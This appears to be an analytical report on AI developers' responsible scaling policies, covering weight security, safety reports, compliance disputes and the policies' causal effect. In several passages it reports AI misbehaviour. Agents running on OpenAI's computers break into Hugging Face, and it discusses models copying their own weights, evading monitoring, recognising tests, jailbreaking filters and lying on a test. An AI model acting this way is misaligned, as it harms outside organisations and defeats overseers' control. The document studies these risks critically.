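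The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group developing a standard for the highest security level, and a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

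Anthropic has meanwhile promised less protection against theft by states. Version 2.2 of its policy required such protection for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) only recommends, for the whole industry, security roughly equal to SL4 at a similar threshold. The company itself promises to research stronger security and monitor its own AI development more closely.

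### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

The three developers specify security in different ways. Anthropic's ASL-3 names the attackers that its protections should stop. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires security controls for models with "High" capability to meet a standard that lists kinds of protection, such as restricted access, layered defences and audits.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework uses RAND's scale, which makes its security targets the easiest to compare with outside expert opinion. It recommends, but does not require, security around SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

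For weapons-related capabilities, Anthropic's standard is more demanding than Google DeepMind's recommendation because it requires protection against organised criminals and corporate spies. OpenAI's standard is harder to rank because it is a list of controls, and outsiders cannot tell from the list how capable an attacker would have to be to get past them.

### When the intruder is a model

Measures that keep intruders out of OpenAI would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents responsible were already running on OpenAI's computers. A limit on outgoing data would probably not have stopped the agents either, because a limit meant to protect the weights has to let ordinary traffic through, and the commands needed to attack another company's systems take up very little data.

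Such a limit would be more useful if a model tried to copy its own weights to another computer, because it would slow the model as much as it would slow a human thief. Stopping the attack on Hugging Face required different measures, such as properly isolating the test environment and monitoring the agents. Anthropic has begun to treat its models as possible insider threats. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

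Measures that protect weights also do little to protect secrets that fit into a few sentences. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the theft of training methods and design ideas, which a person can give away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A competitor with this knowledge might build a similar model without stealing any weights.

### Verdict: made formal and extended, with one new measure

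Developers protected model weights before September 2023, and Anthropic had recommended two-party control before it had a scaling policy. Its policy formalized this protection by requiring stronger security for more capable models and specifying which attackers that security had to stop. With ASL-3, Anthropic added more than 100 further controls. Its limits on outgoing data are the practice most likely to be new, since Anthropic described them as experimental and no frontier developer is publicly known to have used them to protect weights before.

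Even without scaling policies, companies would have protected their weights to some extent, because the files are worth a great deal to competitors. RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that they still spend too little, since they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. A scaling policy could in principle commit a company to the additional security. Anthropic's policy added some protection against criminals, but the company narrowed its promise to protect against insiders just before it first applied its security standard, and later dropped its requirement to prevent theft by states.

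## Publishing evidence about a model's safety

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's servers or sit in on its safety reviews, so most of what they know about a model's risks comes from documents the developer publishes. Before the scaling policies, such documents mainly described a model's risks. Anthropic now also has to argue publicly that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### From model cards to system cards

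In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each trained model. It would state what the model was for, how its makers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. They had in mind fairly narrow tools, such as a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card for that program could show whether it made more mistakes with some faces than others. They proposed a section on ethical concerns, but didn't call for tests of what a malicious user could do with the model.

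OpenAI addressed misuse directly in its 2019 report on GPT-2. It reported how well detectors worked and what its research partners had found, but not which findings would have stopped the release. In 2022 OpenAI published a system card for its image generator, DALL-E 2, which described many problems but gave few figures for how often they occurred. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its first attempt to filter sexual images out of the training data had led the model to produce fewer pictures of women.

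The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was much broader. It listed twelve kinds of risk, with separate sections on disinformation, weapons, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. Nine months later, OpenAI chose almost the same four subjects as the risk categories for its first framework, so it had reported publicly on these dangers before it had a framework.

OpenAI printed answers from an early version of GPT-4 next to answers from the launch version, so readers could see what the safety training had changed. The launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding invented facts on open questions, and 29 points higher when it had to stick to a text it was given. OpenAI described testers' findings on weapons but gave no scores that readers could compare with the next model's. It also left out GPT-4's ability to interpret images and the effects of letting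 customers fine-tune the model.

From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI published more about its models' dangers but less about the models themselves. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had published the size of every version of GPT-2.

OpenAI added image interpretation to GPT-4 in September 2023. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is dated 25 September, six days after Anthropic's scaling policy, but OpenAI had finished training the model in 2022 and had given testers access from March 2023.

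OpenAI reported how the model performed with real users. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, tried it with a group that grew from about 200 blind and low-vision people to 16,000. One tester complained that the model had very confidently described a menu item that wasn't there. OpenAI also reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs.

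OpenAI referred readers to its assessment of GPT-4 for the model's abilities related to weapons and self-copying. It reasoned in a footnote that image input did not meaningfully change these abilities, and said its new tests had not focused on them. But testers found that the model could sometimes understand specialised scientific images and gave often unreliable information about making dangerous chemicals, which makes that conclusion less certain. OpenAI may well have been right, but it gave readers little evidence to check.

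### Results reported against thresholds

Once a developer has published thresholds and a testing schedule, it can report whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the company has kept to its own rules. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its scaling policy in the first year:

- It had finished its latest tests three days late.
- It had replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
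- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- Tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor. But people could tell that a test was three days late only because the company had published a schedule. The disclosure led Anthropic to improve its tracking and also to loosen the rule by lengthening the interval between tests to six months.

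Thresholds are less useful when test results are ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case about the risk of sabotage only for models past the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, the company promised to write such a report for every clearly more capable model, because it no longer wanted to rely only on its judgement of whether a model had passed the threshold. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave readers its reasons as well as its conclusion, arguing that the model did not pose a significant risk of acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

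### The safeguards report of May 2025

Anthropic had already published an argument of this kind about its biological filters. When it first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, it had to show that the new protections met its deployment standard. Engineers call such a document a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

Anthropic argued that novices would need a universal jailbreak for weeks or months, and that its filters and monitoring would prevent them from having one for that long. It judged other routes, such as stealing the weights or abusing an exemption from the filters, to be unlikely.

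Setting out the argument's steps lets readers see where it could fail. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might instead get a good plan from the model quickly and carry it out without further help, in which case a jailbreak that worked only briefly could be enough. The company also warned that it had run its largest tests on earlier, bigger classifiers than the ones it deployed, so the deployed system might be easier to break.

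Anthropic published enough figures for readers to correct one of its own claims, which a shorter report would not have allowed. The company wrote that an unguarded model's answers to eight questions about chemical weapons scored "consistently much higher" than answers people had obtained through jailbreaks. But its table shows that on the second question, the jailbreak answers averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded ones 4.4. This exception hardly damages the argument, since the unguarded answers scored higher on the other seven questions.

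The public version leaves out company secrets, details that could help an attacker, and some preliminary analysis, so readers can see how the argument works but can't fully test it.

Publishing the report also affected decisions inside Anthropic. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that gathering the evidence had helped the company find its biggest weaknesses. Later, when staff considered granting an exemption or changing how the filters worked, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thought this generally discouraged changes that raised risk, though it didn't forbid them. This is one insider's impression, with no count of the changes that staff dropped, but it is plausible because managers who expect to justify a decision in public have a reason to consider it more carefully.

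### Risk Reports since February 2026

The safeguards report covered one kind of danger and one set of protections. In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic began to require regular Risk Reports on the catastrophic risks from all its public models and some internal ones. Anthropic must describe its evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. It has since changed several of the rules.

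| Rule | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Every three to six months | The same |
| Period covered | Up to publication | Up to a date no more than 30 days before publication |
| Internal models covered | Those that could pose significant risks beyond those of public models | Those that could pose significantly more risk than models in an earlier report, through misalignment or automated research |
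| Redactions | Keep them to a minimum | Keep them to a minimum, disclose each one and try to give a reason |
| External review | Required if a model is highly capable and the report is significantly redacted | The same, and also if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it |

Both versions cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company determines, in the period between reports, that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

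In August 2026, under the rule about internal models, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. The public would probably not have learned of it otherwise. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

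The new rule about dates means that a report can omit recently released models. Anthropic published the August report on the 14th and covered the period up to 15 July, the longest gap the policy allows. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report left out Opus 5, which the company released after 15 July. Mowshowitz thought a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. However, a fixed date gives the authors a stable set of facts to analyse, and Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

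Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its discussion of misalignment into eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is pervasively misaligned without the company knowing. The report also lists ways Anthropic might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. This makes the report easier to criticise than a single verdict of "low risk", because a critic can say which claim is weak.

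The policy also requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in its previous report. In August it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological filters on the platforms that collect human feedback. The company had little commercial reason to reveal this failure, so the disclosure is some evidence that the reports are not just advertising.

Redactions limit what the public can check. Anthropic redacted an appendix in its first Risk Report, from February 2026, including the appendix's title in the contents list. Reviewers can see more than the public. METR read five passages missing from the public version of the report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

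Anthropic has to seek such a review only if a model is highly capable and its report is significantly redacted, or if the Trust requests one. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board and Trust decide whether these conditions are met. Until a model reaches that level, the company could redact a report heavily without having to commission a review, unless the Trust requested one. Anthropic has voluntarily shown private versions to METR, but it could stop doing so.

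When a review is required, Anthropic promises to choose experts who have no financial interest in the company and to restrict only their disclosure of confidential information. These terms are better than those METR had in October 2026, when Anthropic could veto the whole review.

Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest than documents written to show that a company has met a standard, but admits that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good. He hopes that other developers will publish their own and that outsiders will compare them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, also welcomes the reports but cautions that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

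### Late, missing and disputed reports

Developers can easily postpone a report or decide that a model doesn't need one, as other launches show. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that it considered the first release experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

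Both explanations rest on labels the developer chose. An experimental model can cause harm if the public can use it. OpenAI had a better argument, since a model weaker than one it has already tested may add little danger. But readers need evidence that the model is weaker in the capabilities that could cause harm.

A similar dispute arose over Google's 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but the company published none with the update, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher was writing about the findings of the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety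 promises.

Google first told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. It later said that additional tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which is reasonable given the timing but not proven. Even if Google did all the tests it should have, the public had no results to examine during that week.

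A published safety report can raise doubts about whether a developer followed its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Deep in the model's safety report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard its framework set for such a model. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear and that the safeguards were required.

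xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a limit in August 2025 on how often its models could lie on a test called MASK. The limit was 50%. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it works as an agent, as coding models often do. That seems right, and xAI would have been more convincing if it had written the exemption before it needed one.

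Outsiders could challenge OpenAI and xAI because each had published a rule and a result. A developer that published neither would have been harder to criticise, so the number of known breaches is a poor measure of which company behaves worst.

### The Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

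These scores aren't fully comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. Of the 13 companies it scored, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney were new to the index. These newcomers can't plausibly explain the whole decline, because the other nine companies could have averaged 58 only if all four newcomers had scored about zero. The stricter criteria may account for more of the decline, but without scores on the old criteria it is hard to say how much disclosure fell.

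The index also covers much besides safety, so a developer can publish a longer safety report and still score worse. The researchers found companies most secretive about their training data and computing power, which OpenAI had already stopped describing for GPT-4. Secrecy about training matters for safety too, because an expert who doesn't know how a company trained a model is less able to judge its claims about hidden abilities or misalignment.

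### What the frameworks leave unstated

Few developers say how much risk they would accept, though they need to do so before they can argue that a risk is acceptable. Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, examined this omission in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

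The typical framework fell furthest short of the companies' combined best practices on who makes and checks decisions.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes and checks decisions | 20% | 75% |
| How the company reduces risks | 21% | 54% |
| How it finds risks | 16% | 47% |
| How it measures risks and sets limits | 17% | 39% |

The last row matters most for safety reports. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already listed, so a report could follow such a framework and still miss a new danger.

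Most companies also wrote in their frameworks only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and they often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies could immediately copy some of the missing practices from other industries. Measuring the risk from AI is harder, and even the best existing practices would score only 39% on it.

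Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are demanding for a young industry. They scored whether a commitment appeared in a framework, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They also finished before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports. Their scores are therefore better evidence of what outsiders could hold companies to in 2025 than of how safely the companies behaved.

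### Verdict: an older document and a newer argument

Developers were publishing model reports before the first scaling policies, and have since formalized and extended the reports. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card already covered weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic then set out in writing when it had to publish reports, and later extended them to some models it uses only internally. Companies still decide for themselves whether a particular model needs a report.

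Publishing an argument that a model's remaining risk is acceptable is a mostly new practice. No frontier developer is publicly known to have done so before September 2023. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI described dangers and safeguards but did not measure them against a standard it had already published. Anthropic published such an argument for its biological safeguards in May 2025 and has had to publish one for its models as a whole since February 2026. It also writes and interprets the standard, so a reader can find an error in its reasoning but can't make the company act on it.

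## How far the policies caused the changes

After September 2023, developers made many of their older safety practices more formal or more demanding. The scaling policies may have caused this, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. A policy's effect is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the policy. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so anyone who credits the policies has to estimate it.

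Comparing averages before and after a policy can overstate its effect if the practice was already growing. Suppose a hypothetical developer hires 10 outside testers in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 40 in 2023, then publishes a scaling policy and hires 100 in 2024. That is 77 more than the earlier average of about 23 a year. But hiring had been doubling every year, and if that trend had continued it would have reached 80 in 2024 without the policy, which leaves only 20 extra testers to attribute to it.

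A before-and-after comparison can also hide a policy's effect. OpenAI gave testers less time in 2025 than it had for GPT-4, although by then it had a framework. Without the framework, competition might have shortened the tests even further. If so, the framework helped, but the comparison would still show only a decline.

### Other reasons for the changes

Models became more capable over this period, and a company selling them would have needed stronger safeguards with or without a policy. Anthropic said in February 2026 that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy, and that they could now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Companies had little reason to monitor AI agents working internally, for example, before capable agents existed.

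The business also changed when ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, turned AI laboratories into sellers of a mass product. This gave them more money for security and filters, but also more customers who might misuse a model. It also gave them competitors to beat, which is why Google hurried to launch Bard. These changes began ten months before the first scaling policy of September 2023 and continued long after it, so comparing practices before and after that month mixes their effects with those of the policies.

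Some of the growth in outside testing has a cause other than the scaling policies. From November 2023, governments set up institutes to test models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American institute access to their models under agreements that a company without a scaling policy could also have signed.

Companies may also have written into their policies what they already planned to do. Anthropic recommended two-party control of model weights in July 2023 and said it was putting such measures in place. Two years later, the same control was among its ASL-3 protections. The policy may have sped up this work, or it may only have relabeled an existing plan.

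A related problem is that the companies chose whether to have a policy. Leaders who worry about catastrophic risks are more likely to publish one and also more likely to pay for safeguards, so policies and safeguards would tend to appear together even if the policies had no effect.

### The White House commitments

The strongest rival explanation is the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the US government two months before Anthropic published the first scaling policy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The President and Vice President had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, according to the White House fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*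 (2023). The leading developers had therefore been under government pressure for several months when the first scaling policy appeared.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than those then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Like the scaling policies, they were mainly about the next generation of models, and they covered many of the same topics.

| Subject | What companies promised the White House | What the first frameworks added |
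|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders, covering weapons, hacking, use of tools, self-copying and social harms | A testing schedule, capability thresholds and a stated response to bad results |
| Security | Access to weights only for staff who need it, secure storage and a programme to detect insider threats | Stronger protection for more capable models |
| Reporting | Public reports on a model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | Regular internal reports, such as those to Anthropic's board |

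Weapons, hacking and self-copying were on the White House list before they appeared in any scaling policy, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for all three even earlier. The policies therefore weren't the reason developers focused on these dangers, and they did little to bring about red-teaming or public model reports.

The scaling policies are more likely to have caused the link between test results and companies' decisions. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the White House commitments did not explicitly state how red-teaming results would inform companies' decisions about their models. A signatory could have found that its model helped people make weapons, published the finding, and sold the model unchanged without breaking its promise on testing. The commitments therefore can't explain the thresholds, the testing schedules or the promises to pause.

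The White House commitments raise the same doubts about cause as the scaling policies do. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note written within days of the announcement, observed that many AI companies already practised red-teaming, so for those companies the commitment to red-teaming was a promise to continue an existing practice.

In October 2023 the British science and technology ministry published guidance on what it called responsible capability scaling. According to *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), the guidance contained 27 recommended practices, including setting risk thresholds, preparing to pause training and telling the authorities when a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI published its framework two months later. That timing is consistent with a response to Anthropic, the White House, the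 British guidance or OpenAI's own earlier work on GPT-4.

### How well companies kept those commitments

If the White House commitments had a large effect, companies should at least be able to show that they kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. It answers each question for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the other cases with their co-authors.

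The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting but only 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered every kind of risk the commitments listed.

Protection of model weights scored lowest, at 17%, and would still be lowest at 23%, the other figure the paper gives. The figures differ because the paper's tables give the data-analysis firm Palantir full marks, while its text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero.

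A zero here means a company published too little, though it may still have guarded its weights well. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, and they had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on reporting. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of the three security questions, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping thieves.

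The study is good evidence that a public promise to a government does not by itself produce checkable results. It is much less useful for separating the effect of the White House commitments from that of the scaling policies, because the researchers counted evidence from both. For instance, Anthropic got credit for a programme against insider threats that it had described as part of its security standard. Microsoft matched Anthropic and OpenAI on weight security although it did not publish its own framework until 2025, so a company could score well on that measure without one.

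The companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would again be self-selection. They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they changed because of it. No developer is known to have done this for its scaling policy in 2023 or 2024, though such a report would have been better evidence of what the policy caused than anything now available.

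### Biological safeguards at three companies

The order of events can rule out some explanations for the changes, and that order is clearest for biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that it would help someone create such a weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite the companies' own reports on the three models.

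| Company | First framework | Model whose tests were inconclusive | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Classifiers that can stop an answer partway, and more than 100 security controls |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | A two-stage filter for biology, with tighter security |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring |

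Each framework preceded the company's biological safeguards by 14 to 20 months, so it cannot merely have described safeguards that already existed. The companies also acted on suspicion, without proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic's suspicion had some basis. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that Claude Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons.

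The dates also fit other explanations. The frameworks appeared over eight months, but the safeguards arrived within about three months of each other. If the frameworks had determined the timing, Google DeepMind, whose framework came last, would be expected to have added safeguards well after the others. More likely, the three companies' models became good enough at biology at about the same time, and this determined when the companies acted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also have been following Anthropic, which had published its method for building classifiers that January and applied it in May.

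The frameworks do more to explain how the companies responded to ambiguous test results. In 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 without settling whether the final version could copy itself. In 2025 it again lacked a firm answer, about a different danger, but added safeguards before launching GPT-5. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 was far more capable. But by then all three companies had stated in writing that certain abilities would require more protection, which made an inconclusive test harder to ignore.

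The order of events at Anthropic is the most informative evidence. Anthropic wrote that it had begun preparing the ASL-3 protections although Claude Sonnet 3.7, its latest model at the time, did not need them. Its announcement said it wanted to develop and refine them "before we needed them". So an alarming test of Claude Opus 4 can't have started the work. A policy that would have blocked the next launch is an obvious candidate for what made Anthropic prepare in advance. General foresight is another, though a company with foresight and no deadline often puts more urgent work first.

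A fairer test would compare these companies with one that had an equally capable model but no framework. By late 2025 at least twelve developers, including all the best-known ones, had frameworks, so very few were left for comparison.

### What Anthropic says the policy achieved

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it assessed whether the original had worked. It had wanted the policy to be a "forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as launch requirements. It concluded that it had, and named the biological classifiers as the main example. Anthropic had also wanted competitors to adopt similar policies, and said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so within a few months. It was less satisfied with its effort to build agreement about the risks. It reported "some of this effect", but said the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments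 to act.

Anthropic has an interest in readers believing that its old policy worked. It sells itself partly on its reputation for caution, and it published the assessment in the same announcement that loosened the policy.

Anthropic's admission that thresholds are ambiguous and that governments won't respond to them deserves only a little more trust than a claim of success would, because it also makes dropping the promise to pause look more reasonable. The ambiguity seems real, though, since METR, which has no need to excuse Anthropic, later found the same problem.

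The claim about Anthropic's own safeguards has the best support. Holden Karnofsky and the researchers who built the classifiers both linked that work to the policy, although they are insiders too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalled that preparing for ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but preparing for ASL-4 was not, because its goals were so daunting that staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. Since the company and its concern for safety were the same in both cases, this difference counts against the view that Anthropic's culture alone explains its safeguards. It also suggests that the policy helped mainly where staff thought they could meet the target.

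Karnofsky also thinks that staff worked towards the policy's goals because everyone knew that the company had declared them publicly and that its leaders supported them. He does not think the threat of a pause made the policy effective. Later events give his view some support. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced many of its firm requirements with a public roadmap of non-binding goals. One goal was to attack its own safeguards more effectively than its human bounty hunters could, and by October it had an automated attacker that could do this. Anthropic met the goal without having threatened to stop training if it failed, though rapid progress in AI must have made the goal easier to reach.

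The claim about competitors is harder to assess. OpenAI took three months, which is a fair reading of "a few", but Google DeepMind took eight. GovAI agrees that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. This is useful support from outside the company, but GovAI doesn't say how it knows. If the dates are a reason to credit Anthropic with the spread of frameworks, its example may also have encouraged weaker promises. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors' behaviour in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote comparable exceptions within six months.

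### Careful testing without a framework

Sceptics can argue from OpenAI's record that a scaling policy is neither necessary for careful testing nor enough to ensure it. OpenAI and outside experts tested GPT-4 for months before any developer had such a policy. In 2024, with its own policy in force, OpenAI completed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a week.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 thoroughly before it had a framework, which is a good reason to doubt that frameworks caused all later caution. It is a weaker reason to think that frameworks do nothing. OpenAI's managers chose to do that testing when the company had few serious competitors, and nothing obliged them to do the same for the next model. A written rule is supposed to matter most when managers would rather skip a step, as was the case with GPT-4o. The rule ensured that GPT-4o was tested, but not that testers had enough time to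 do the work comfortably.

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would slow development significantly because of a scaling policy. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra under its rule for Critical models. The pause was short and partial, so his prediction largely holds, but the rule did have some effect.

Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection, about what promoters of scaling policies might have done instead. One estimated that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into testing for dangerous abilities and making commitments based on those tests, and thought more of it should have gone into persuading governments to slow AI down directly. Others thought the estimate too high, and a METR staff member replied that METR had hired few people away from full-time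 technical safety work. Karnofsky answered that he had seen roughly no political appetite for an immediate slowdown. If he is right, the alternative would have achieved little, but no one had put comparable effort into it, so its prospects are hard to judge.

### How frameworks spread to other companies and into law

Governments probably did more than Anthropic's example to spread frameworks beyond the first three developers. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. That summit took place in February 2025. More than half of the twelve frameworks that Bengio and colleagues counted appeared in 2025, which fits a deadline better than gradual copying of a competitor. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the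 Seoul agreement, so the summit may have influenced that framework too.

The Seoul agreement drew on more than one source. The idea of a published framework came from METR and Anthropic. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also lists promises to protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and study social risks. These closely follow the White House commitments of 2023.

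Lawmakers then began to require what companies had been doing voluntarily. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules. A code of practice published in 2025 explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet them through testing, risk assessment, security and incident reports. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

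Anthropic says only that the principles behind voluntary policies like its own "helped to inform" these rules, while GovAI calls the companies' frameworks a foundation for them. The rules closely resemble the frameworks, and lawmakers had few other models for managing catastrophic risks from AI. But the EU was already negotiating its AI Act when Anthropic published its policy, and the White House had announced in July 2023 that it would seek legislation. Governments would probably have regulated frontier developers in some way without the scaling policies. The policies gave them a ready-made form for the rules and evidence that companies could accept it.

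That also limited what lawmakers adopted. Karnofsky observed that much of the most promising legislation essentially requires developers to have something like a scaling policy, and that no legislature had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. He thought it much easier for a government to require what developers already do. One LessWrong commenter, who had defended the original policy, said that its promise had depended heavily on turning such commitments into regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely. The commenter presumably meant laws enforcing the thresholds, since laws requiring companies to publish frameworks already existed.

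From 2025 onwards, these laws make it harder to isolate the effect of the policies. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026 because its own policy required them, but GovAI notes that their contents broadly match what California and the EU code already expected developers to report to the authorities. Anthropic would therefore have had to gather much of the information anyway, though it went further than other developers had by choosing to publish the reports and explain its reasoning in them.
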